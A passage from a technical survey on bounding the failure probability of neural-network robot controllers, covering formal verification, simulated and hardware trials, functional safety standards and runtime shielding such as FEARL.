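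2. For each piece and each possible outcome of the action, calculate a box that contains every state the robot could reach. Count that box as a failure if any part of it touches a failure state.
3. Repeat both steps for the new boxes until the horizon.
4. Work backwards from the last step to find the highest possible failure probability for each starting box.

The resulting network of boxes is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each state offers one or more choices and each choice leads to new states with known probabilities. The "choices" here are the pieces of a box. Since the robot could be in any of them, the program uses the most dangerous one. If $F_k(B)$ is the bound for box $B$ with $k$ steps left, then

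$$F_k(B)=\max_j\sum_w q_{j,w}\,F_{k-1}(B_{j,w}),$$

where $j$ runs over the pieces, $w$ over the outcomes of the action, $q_{j,w}$ is the probability of an outcome, and $B_{j,w}$ is the box it leads to. A box that touches a failure state has $F=1$, and any other box has $F_0=0$.

Suppose a robot moves along a track with a drop at position 10. The controller moves it forward by 1 when its position is below 9 and back by 1 otherwise, and each move has a 20% chance of happening twice. We want to bound the probability that the robot falls within two steps, for any starting position from 7 up to 9.

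If we treat all these positions as one box, a double move takes the robot to between 9 and 11. This range touches the drop, so we count every double move, which has probability 0.2, as a failure. A single move takes the robot to between 8 and 10. From the lower half of that range, it could fall on the next step with probability 0.2, while from the upper half it turns back. Using the more dangerous half, we get a bound of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%.

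No starting position actually has a 36% chance of a fall. A robot that starts between 8 and 9 falls on its first step with probability 20%; otherwise, it lands above 9 and turns back. A robot that starts between 7 and 8 can fall only on its second step, with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The 36% adds the first robot's risk to the second's, though no single robot faces both. If we split the starting box at 8, we get the correct values of 20% and 16%. MOSAIC refines its results in the same way, by splitting starting boxes whose bounds are too high and recalculating.

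Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, whose state has two variables, and on CartPole, which has four. Each controller had three layers of 64 neurons. With a horizon of seven steps, the analysis took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 boxes for the pendulum, and about 30 minutes and up to 75,000 boxes for CartPole. In both cases, MOSAIC found starting regions with a failure bound at or near zero. However, training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so seven steps are less than 1% of a full episode.

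### Controllers that choose at random

MOSAIC assumes that the controller always takes the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to controllers that assign a probability to each action and choose at random. These probabilities vary within a region, so the program gives each action a range of probabilities, and the model becomes an interval Markov decision process.

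Suppose the controller turns left with a probability between 20% and 50% in some region, and otherwise turns right. If the failure bound is 30% after a left turn and 10% after a right turn, the worst case is a left turn half the time, which gives a bound of 20%. If we knew the probability of a left turn was exactly 20%, the bound would be 14%. Because a wide range can loosen the bound in this way, the program keeps splitting a region until the probability range for every action is narrower than a chosen limit.

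To find these ranges, the program first computes the lowest and highest scores the network can give each action in the region. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum. The paper's formula uses one minus each competing score's minimum instead of the minimum itself. This can put the upper bound below the true probability, so the formula is probably a misprint.

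The researchers also tried other shapes for the regions, including octagons, whose slanted sides can follow the controller's decision boundaries more closely than rectangles can. To save time, the program can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it, but this may loosen the bound. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Steps | Shape | Widest range allowed for an action's probability | Merging | Failure bound | Time |
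|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, few starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 10 points | Yes | 0% | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 10 points | Yes | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 10 points | No | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | Octagons | 10 points | Yes | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 50 points | Yes | 62% | 29 min |
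| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 33 points | No | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 50 points | Yes | 5.7% | 71 min |

In the bouncing-ball task, the controller hits a ball with a paddle and fails if the ball stops bouncing. Analysis with octagons proved that it never fails within 20 steps, so the 63% bound from rectangles is due entirely to overly coarse regions. The cruise-control bound fell from 62% to 3.1% with finer regions. The method gives only upper bounds, so we can't tell from a high figure alone whether the controller is dangerous or the regions are too large. For the pendulum, analyses with octagons and with narrower ranges ran past the three-hour limit.

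A low bound can also be misleading if the horizon is short. In the cruise-control task, the controller follows a car travelling at 28 m/s and can speed up or slow down by 1 m/s². It may start only 3 m behind at 32 m/s. Slowing to the other car's speed would shrink the gap by 8 m, so no controller can avoid a collision from that start. Even with full braking, the cars collide after about 0.84 seconds. A bound of 3.1% is possible only because the seven steps end before the collision.

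We could cover a longer run by repeating a short bound, but only if the robot always ends each block of steps either in one of the verified starting regions or in failure. By the union bound, the chance of failure over the whole run is then at most the sum of the bounds for the blocks. A bound of zero per block stays zero for a run of any length, but the pendulum's bound of 5.7% per six steps adds up to more than 100% after 18 blocks, or 108 steps.

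The equations for the TurtleBot3 would also be hard to write. The program would have to predict eleven laser readings after every move, which requires an exact floor plan and a model of anyone walking through the building.

### Counting failures in complete runs

If we can run the controller, we can estimate how often it fails without using equations. For each run, we draw a starting situation, let the robot finish the task and record whether it failed. Each run counts as one observation, so it doesn't matter how the decisions within it depend on one another. The binomial bounds used for single inputs then apply to the probability of failure per run, provided the runs are independent.

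In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test controllers without access to their networks. They trained controllers with four algorithms on each of three simulated robots, then ran every controller 10,000 times per test condition. A run failed if the robot didn't complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeded 100. A controller passed if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%, with 90% confidence across all nine noise settings in a test.

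Only two of the twelve controllers passed without added noise. The table shows these two and two that failed. TRPO-Lagrangian is a training algorithm that limits safety costs, while PPO optimizes only the reward.

| Robot | Training | Task failures | Safety failures | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Point robot | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
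| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Car | PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | Fail |

The PPO car completed its task in all 10,000 runs but was unsafe in almost a fifth of them. The TRPO-Lagrangian car narrowly failed because the researchers required all nine bounds to hold at once. If they had tested only one setting, the car's upper bound would have been about 4.9% and it would have passed. The verdicts also depend on the cost limit of 100, since a run can include some unsafe moments and still count as safe.

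Simulation also makes it easy to change the conditions. GS and colleagues added noise to the point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, at 10% of each variable's range. Its failure rate stayed at about 3% when only its actions were noisy, but rose to 68% when its observations were noisy as well. They haven't yet tested the method on hardware.

Hardware trials don't depend on a realistic simulator, but they take far longer. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes per run. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take 120 hours at that speed. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 1,200 hours.

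Robotics researchers usually do far fewer trials. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), 20 trials without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and 50 trials lower this to 5.8%. Researchers would need about 356 trials per controller to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. The survey also warns that trials may not be independent if they share a setup or an operator. For example, if 50 trials are split into five sessions, a misaligned camera could spoil every trial in a session. In the worst case, there are only five independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 45% even if all 50 trials succeed.

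Many papers don't give enough information to calculate such a bound. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated the number of trials behind a reported success rate. Definitions of success also varied widely. One paper required the hand to hold an object above the table for 20 seconds, and another required half a second in simulation.

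Results can also be recorded incorrectly. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a benchmark in which five of 200 scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the controller had done anything meaningful. A controller that did nothing would have succeeded 2.5% of the time. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched the recording of every other claimed success.

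Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials needed to choose between two controllers. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, a sequential test stays valid when we check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials. Part of the reduction comes from scoring how far the robot got with its task instead of recording only success or failure. These scores help show which controller performs better, but they don't measure safety.

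### Adding simulated runs to a few real ones

Simulated runs are cheap but may be biased, and hardware runs are realistic but scarce. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined them in a method named SureSim. They tested a controller in the same situations on hardware and in simulation, and used these pairs to correct the average from a much larger number of simulated runs:

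$$\text{estimate}=\text{average simulated score}+\text{average of (real score}-\text{simulated score) over the pairs}$$

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated situations. In 60 paired situations, it succeeds 80% of the time on hardware and 88% in simulation. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimate is 82%. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the situations that matter.

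Badithela and colleagues took a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with about 120 other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, plus 700 more in simulation only, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for hardware alone. Adding simulation reduced the number of hardware trials needed by just over 25%. Each object counted as one trial but required five attempts from different positions, so 60 trials meant 300 attempts on the real robot.

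The reduction in trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the tomato controller. For a larger model trained on several objects, it was 0.59, and the method needed about 20% fewer trials. When the researchers left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulated runs no longer helped. Adding more simulated runs can't fix this, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of paired real and simulated runs. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the correction varies less than the real scores only when the correlation between real and simulated scores is above 0.5.

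*Sim2Val* (2025) describes a related method, control variates, for self-driving cars and four-legged robots. The method multiplies the simulated scores in both parts of the estimate by a factor that depends on their correlation with the real scores, so even a weak correlation helps. If the real and simulated scores vary equally and simulation is unlimited, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of real trials needed by 9%. However, the factor and the remaining uncertainty must be estimated from few pairs of real and simulated runs. Badithela and colleagues found that confidence intervals from one such method could become less reliable as they added simulated runs.

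Neither method makes up for the shortage of evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a robot completes 60 paired runs without a failure on hardware or in simulation. There could still be a type of accident that the simulator never reproduces. The 60 real runs only show, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 4.9% per run, and a million more simulated runs wouldn't lower that limit.

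Some researchers are replacing hand-built simulators with world models, neural networks that predict a video of what will happen after the robot acts. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares the predicted and real success rates of six controllers in 90 matched sessions each, and finds a correlation of 0.983. This is strong evidence that the model can rank those controllers. But its predicted failure rates could still be far too low, because a model that missed half of every controller's failures would have a perfect correlation.

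World models can err in this direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had actually failed. According to the fitted line, a controller with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The new model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The comparison treated a conventional simulator as the ground truth, so the error relative to a real robot could be larger.

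### What each route requires

| Route | Model of the environment | Starting situations | Number of runs | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, as in MOSAIC | Equations for every action and the probability of each fault | Only their range | None | Every start in the range, up to the horizon |
| Simulated trials | A simulator | A distribution to draw from | Thousands per test condition | The average over simulated starts |
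| Hardware trials | None | A distribution that people can recreate physically | About 3,000 without a failure for a limit of 0.1% | The average over real starts |
| Paired trials, as in SureSim | A simulator that predicts individual real results | The same distribution for both | Tens of pairs and hundreds or thousands of simulated runs | The average over real starts |

An average failure rate can hide a dangerous starting position. If a robot fails every time it starts in a certain corner, but only 1% of its runs start there, trials will give a failure rate of about 1%. Someone who always starts it there will see it fail every time. MOSAIC would give the corner its own failure-rate bound of 100%.

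If new users choose different starting positions, we can reweight MOSAIC's bounds for each region without rerunning the verifier, as with the labelled cells in the previous section. With trials, we can do the same only if we recorded where each run started and have enough runs from each region.

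## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Whoever decides whether a robot may work near people, living tissue or expensive equipment can use the figures from the previous sections only if they know exactly what each one measures.

### What a report has to state

The table lists eight things a report should state and shows whether each is stated for one published figure, the 3.07% mean violation rate that Pore and colleagues give for their surgical controller, Safe-PPO.

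| Item | What the report should state | The 3.07% for Safe-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Property set | Every rule, and the known hazards that no rule covers | Eleven limits on the position of the instrument's tip. No rule covers soft tissue, pulling force or the shaft |
| Property regions | The interval for every input, and how the rates are combined | Limits in words, without intervals. The figure is a plain mean |
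| Undecided cells | Their share, and whether they count as violating | The program splits cells until it can decide them, but the paper gives no smallest step or remaining share |
| Input distribution | How often each input occurs in use | Uniform over a box of mostly impossible inputs. A plot of 1,000 runs shows visited inputs, without counts |
| Confidence | Sampling error, and variation between training runs | Neither. The learning curves average four training runs, but there is only one set of violation rates |
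| Horizon | One decision, one run or one hour | One decision |
| Controller version | The exact network, any randomness in its choices, and any shield | The trained Safe-PPO, with some randomness and no shield. The paper doesn't identify the training run |
| Simulation and hardware | Where the tests took place, and how the real robot differs | Simulation only. The researchers plan tests on artificial tissue |

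Despite these gaps, the figure supports the conclusion that the safety penalty improved the controller, and the separate rates draw attention to the limit near the spine. The figure doesn't support using the controller on a patient, which Pore and colleagues don't propose. But they claim in their abstract that formal analysis "guarantees safety with high confidence", which is hard to reconcile with a controller that moves the wrong way on 24.4% of the inputs at that limit. An exact calculation justifies high confidence in the violation rate, even when that rate is high.

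Omitted hazards are the hardest item to check, because a list of rules doesn't show what is missing from it. A hazard analysis such as STPA helps. For each hazard it identifies, the designers can record which rule or other protection, such as a fence, addresses it, or that nothing does.

The controller version should cover the surrounding software as well as the network's weights. For example, if a software update changed the scale of the laser readings, a threshold of 0.07 would correspond to a different distance, and the old violation rate would no longer apply.

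### Failure rates in functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control functions that protect people, such as an emergency stop. Its main standard for machinery, ISO 13849-1, sorts these functions into five performance levels. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the failure rates, from which the last column follows:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one failure in |
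|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Schneider Electric labels the middle column a probability. The 2023 edition of the standard renamed this quantity the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour", without technical changes, according to a summary by DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers.

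BSI (2023), the British standards body, explains that a dangerous failure prevents a safety function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. If an emergency stop doesn't respond, that is a dangerous failure even if nobody gets hurt. If a learned controller steers towards a person, but a separate safety function is responsible for stopping the robot and does so, the controller's error doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

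The rate mainly concerns hardware. Engineers calculate it from the arrangement of the components, how long they last, how many of its own faults the system detects, and the chance that one cause disables several parts. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives more precise formulas for one or two parallel channels. For software, the standard relies on careful design. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* lists an annex on avoiding systematic failures through software design. A control system can therefore have a very low calculated failure rate even if nobody has estimated how often a neural network inside it selects a bad action.

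ISO 10218 applies these levels to industrial robots. The previous edition required level d for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition instead gives a default level for each function: c for an emergency stop, and d for a protective stop or for holding the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. Designers can deviate from these defaults if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only level b. Since 7 September 2026, a manufacturer in the EU who follows the standard can presume that the robot meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

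ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard that covers the robots themselves, excludes medical robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. It could apply to a Panda arm in a factory, but not to the surgical instrument or to a TurtleBot3 in a public building.

The border between levels c and d is one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision. At that speed, the TurtleBot3 controller, with its invented violation probability of 0.1%, would break its rule 36 times an hour. If only violations could cause dangerous failures, then to stay within the limit, at most one in 36 million violations could be dangerous. The per-decision limit is not a target for the violation rate, which doesn't measure harm.

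### Why testing alone cannot show such rates

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, by the $3/n$ rule. One robot would have to run for 342 years, or a hundred robots for almost three and a half. Every robot would have to use the same controller under the same conditions throughout.

Butler and Finelli make the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where they apply it to a stricter requirement. They consider software, such as an aircraft's flight control, that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

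They also examine whether developers could shorten the test by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge one exception. The test can be short enough if a program rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run it much faster. A neural network tested by itself seems to qualify. At a million samples every half second, showing a violation probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ would take about 15 hours. They warn that testers must also establish whether each answer is right, but a program can check this automatically against a written safety property.

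However, the samples would have to match the distribution of inputs in use extremely closely. If one decision in a billion involved an unforeseen input on which the controller failed, the true failure probability would be 36 times the limit. Fast sampling can therefore show that the controller is very unlikely to break a written rule under a stated distribution, but it cannot show that harm is equally unlikely.

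### What other evidence can contribute

Like Butler and Finelli, Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest reliability claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

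Neither position requires testing to supply all the evidence. Developers can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place, and support each claim with the kind of evidence that suits it. For a mobile robot, a proof could show that the network never breaks a rule, a hazard analysis could justify the choice of rules, hardware calculations could cover the sensors and brakes, and trials could reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

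Some of the most useful evidence concerns what happens after the controller makes a bad decision. ISO 10218 includes limits on pressure and force for robots that work without a fence, and distinguishes between clamping a person's hand and pushing their arm aside. If a robot is too weak and slow to exceed those limits, its controller can make many more mistakes before anyone gets hurt, and measuring force is far easier than collecting three million hours of operation. This argument doesn't apply to a surgical instrument near the spine.

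The failure probabilities of two protections can be multiplied only if the protections fail independently. If the controller errs in one decision in 10,000 and its shield fails one time in 10,000, multiplying gives one in 100 million. But if both read the same laser scanner, one bad reading can defeat them together. Butler and Finelli object to the same step in systems with several separately written programs. They argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak.

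Another form of the argument uses a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose experts put the chance of a fault in it at one in 1,000. In the worst case, a faulty second channel misses all the controller's errors, so the probability of an uncorrected error is at most one in 10 million per decision. This argument doesn't assume that two faulty programs fail at different times. But the figure of one in 1,000 is a judgement, and a misunderstanding of the task could make both numbers too low. Even at one in 10 million, a controller making ten decisions a second could average one uncorrected error every 280 hours.

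### Four responses to a non-zero rate

The simplest response to a violation is to reject the controller and try another, but this may never produce one without violations. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers for each of two navigation tasks. They report in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that formal analysis found none that was safe on all inputs. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best controllers had no collisions in 100 test runs, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for each.

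A second table in the same paper reports collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% for these five controllers without a shield. If these are percentages of runs, the chance of seeing no collisions in 100 runs would be 54% to 81%, so the test without collisions was weak evidence even about ordinary operation.

Retraining on the violating inputs may lower the rate, but the new controller needs a full new set of measurements. Training the surgical controllers on some limits made them worse at others, and a controller that takes different paths also receives different inputs.

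The designers can also narrow the permitted workspace or the range of tasks. For the surgical instrument, they could exclude the lowest fifth of the y-range, where most of the plotted violations lay. Something other than the learned controller would have to enforce the new limit, because the controller was not trained to turn back there.

The remaining option is to keep the controller and add a shield. This leaves the learned behaviour unchanged wherever it is safe, but the robot then depends on a second program that has to be correct and fast.

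### Looking up violating inputs at run time

The list of violating boxes that ProVe produces can be used to build a simple shield. Before each action, the robot checks whether its current input falls in any box on the list. Corsi and colleagues considered this shield for the Panda arm, which takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2 degrees. At the low violation rates of their trained controllers, searching the whole list always took less than 0.01 seconds, so the arm could check every step without a delay. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search took about 1.02 seconds, or roughly the time of a hundred steps.

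Search time depends on the number of boxes rather than their volume, so a better index might make longer lists practical. The list must also include any undecided cells, or the search will miss any violations inside them. The search only detects a problem, so the robot also needs a safe replacement action. Stopping isn't always safe for an instrument that is holding tissue.

### Verification-guided shielding

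In Particle World, a conventional shield that checked every action removed all collisions but made each run's computation 31 to 40 times as long, even though it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi, Amir and colleagues therefore switch the shield off wherever verification has shown that the controller needs no help. Their method has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that may be unsafe.
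2. Marabou, a complete verifier, checks the probably safe boxes. Any box with a violation joins the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged boxes may include safe inputs, which only means that the shield is sometimes on unnecessarily.
4. A logic program rewrites the unsafe boxes as one compact formula.
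5. Another program generates a shield from the safety specification. The robot uses it only when its input lies in an unsafe box.

Preparing each Particle World controller took between one and a half and two and a half hours, almost all of it spent on Marabou. The table gives the ranges for five controllers per task, with computing times relative to a run without a shield.

| Result | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
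|---|---|---|
| Steps with the guided shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time, shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Computing time, guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

The guided shield is clearly faster, but 13 times the original computing time could still be too slow for some robots. The absolute times depend partly on the 1,000 formulas the researchers gave the shield to check. They left out step 4 of the method because the formula was slightly slower to check than the list of boxes. For mapless navigation, they also skipped Marabou, so those results have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee, which allows a small share of violations in boxes where the shield is off.

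The shield's guarantee depends on a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action. If the floor is slippery and the model assumes good grip, an action the shield approves may still end in a collision.

### FEARL

Corsi, Kim and Fox extended this approach to robots with foundation models in a two-part controller called FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning). Its small safety module receives 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1 from the foundation model, along with readings from the safety sensors. The rules must hold for every value of these numbers, so the researchers can replace the foundation model without changing the form of the verification. If they retrain the safety module, they have to repeat the verification.

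They tested FEARL in three simulated domains:

- In Playground, a disc moves around a square arena to a coloured circle named in the instruction. The safety input is its position, and four rules forbid moving towards a boundary that is within 10% of the arena's width.
- In indoor navigation, a wheeled Stretch 2 robot looks for a goal in a room of 6 by 6 metres. Its safety inputs are eleven laser distances, and five rules forbid certain actions when an obstacle is within 0.2 m.
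- In outdoor navigation, a four-legged Unitree GO2 crosses an area of 16 by 16 metres. Its safety inputs are its position and heading, and ten rules forbid moving outwards within 2 m of the boundary.

The indoor task has two versions. One uses a custom model, and the other uses SmolVLA, a ready-made model of about 256 million parameters that normally turns images and instructions directly into robot actions. The table lists the success rate without the shield, then with it. The violation rate is the share of runs without the shield that contained a violation. All rates are averages over three seeds.

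| Task | Certified volume | Verification time | Success | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

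With the shield on, none of the four versions had a violation. If each of the three seeds had 100 runs, each version's violation rate is below about 1% per run, with 95% confidence. The shield can reduce performance, because a safe replacement action doesn't necessarily bring the robot closer to its goal. The researchers call the loss small, which is true of three versions, but the SmolVLA robot's success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

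Corsi, Kim and Fox explain the small losses with a bound on how much the shield can reduce reward. The bound is correct but too loose to explain them. It multiplies the number of steps in a run by the maximum occupancy density, the uncertified volume and the highest possible return. Even for Playground, with 500 steps, 0.6% uncertified and a maximum density of 1, the lowest possible, it allows a loss of three times the highest return.

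In an arena of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, the physical Stretch robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs with the shield and 11 of 18 without it. Five of the unshielded runs ended in a collision, but the seven shielded runs that failed all did so in other ways. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would happen in unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so it probably helped. But 18 runs without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate with the shield is below 15%.

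The verification for this robot was also weaker than in simulation, because the researchers reduced the number of samples per box from 3,500 to 100. They state with 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is wrong. By the formula behind ε-ProVe, however, 100 violation-free samples support a 0.5% limit for a single box with only 39% confidence. At 97.6% confidence, the limit would be about 3.7%.

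### What FEARL's safety depends on

In one hardware run, the tracker gave a wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles because the indoor rules use only the laser. The outdoor robot lacks this protection because its safety inputs come from its estimated position. Its rules also cover only the boundary, so its record of zero violations is no evidence that it would avoid a person.

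The indoor rules show why a report has to define its regions exactly. One rule forbids driving forward when readings 5 to 7 are between 0 and 0.2 m. If all three must be short, a table leg 5 cm wide and 20 cm straight ahead doesn't trigger the rule, because it blocks only the middle beam. With that requirement, the five rules apply to less than 1% of the possible laser readings. If one short reading is enough, they apply to 53%.

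Under either interpretation, obstacles close on both sides can rule out all three of the robot's actions, leaving the shield no safe action to substitute. If one short reading is enough to rule out an action, this happens on 8.5% of the possible readings.

The certificate also assumes that the laser readings are right. The physical robot's software averages each distance over the last three to five scans, taken at about ten scans a second. If somebody steps in front of the robot and a reading drops from 2 m to 0.1 m, a five-scan average falls below 0.2 m only when all five scans show the person, about 0.4 seconds after the first. The robot would travel 10 cm in that time at the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 m/s.

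If the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance of 3 m. Both the safety module and the shield could therefore treat a surface that returns no signal, such as clean glass, as open space. Recording zero would be more cautious but would stop the robot more often.

If people's safety depends on the shield, the scanner, the software that processes its readings and the computer that runs the shield together perform a safety function. On an industrial robot, that function would need its own performance level. The alternative is to rely on a conventional scanner and stopping system with a known failure rate to protect people, and to use the learned controller's certificate to reduce how often that system has to stop the robot.
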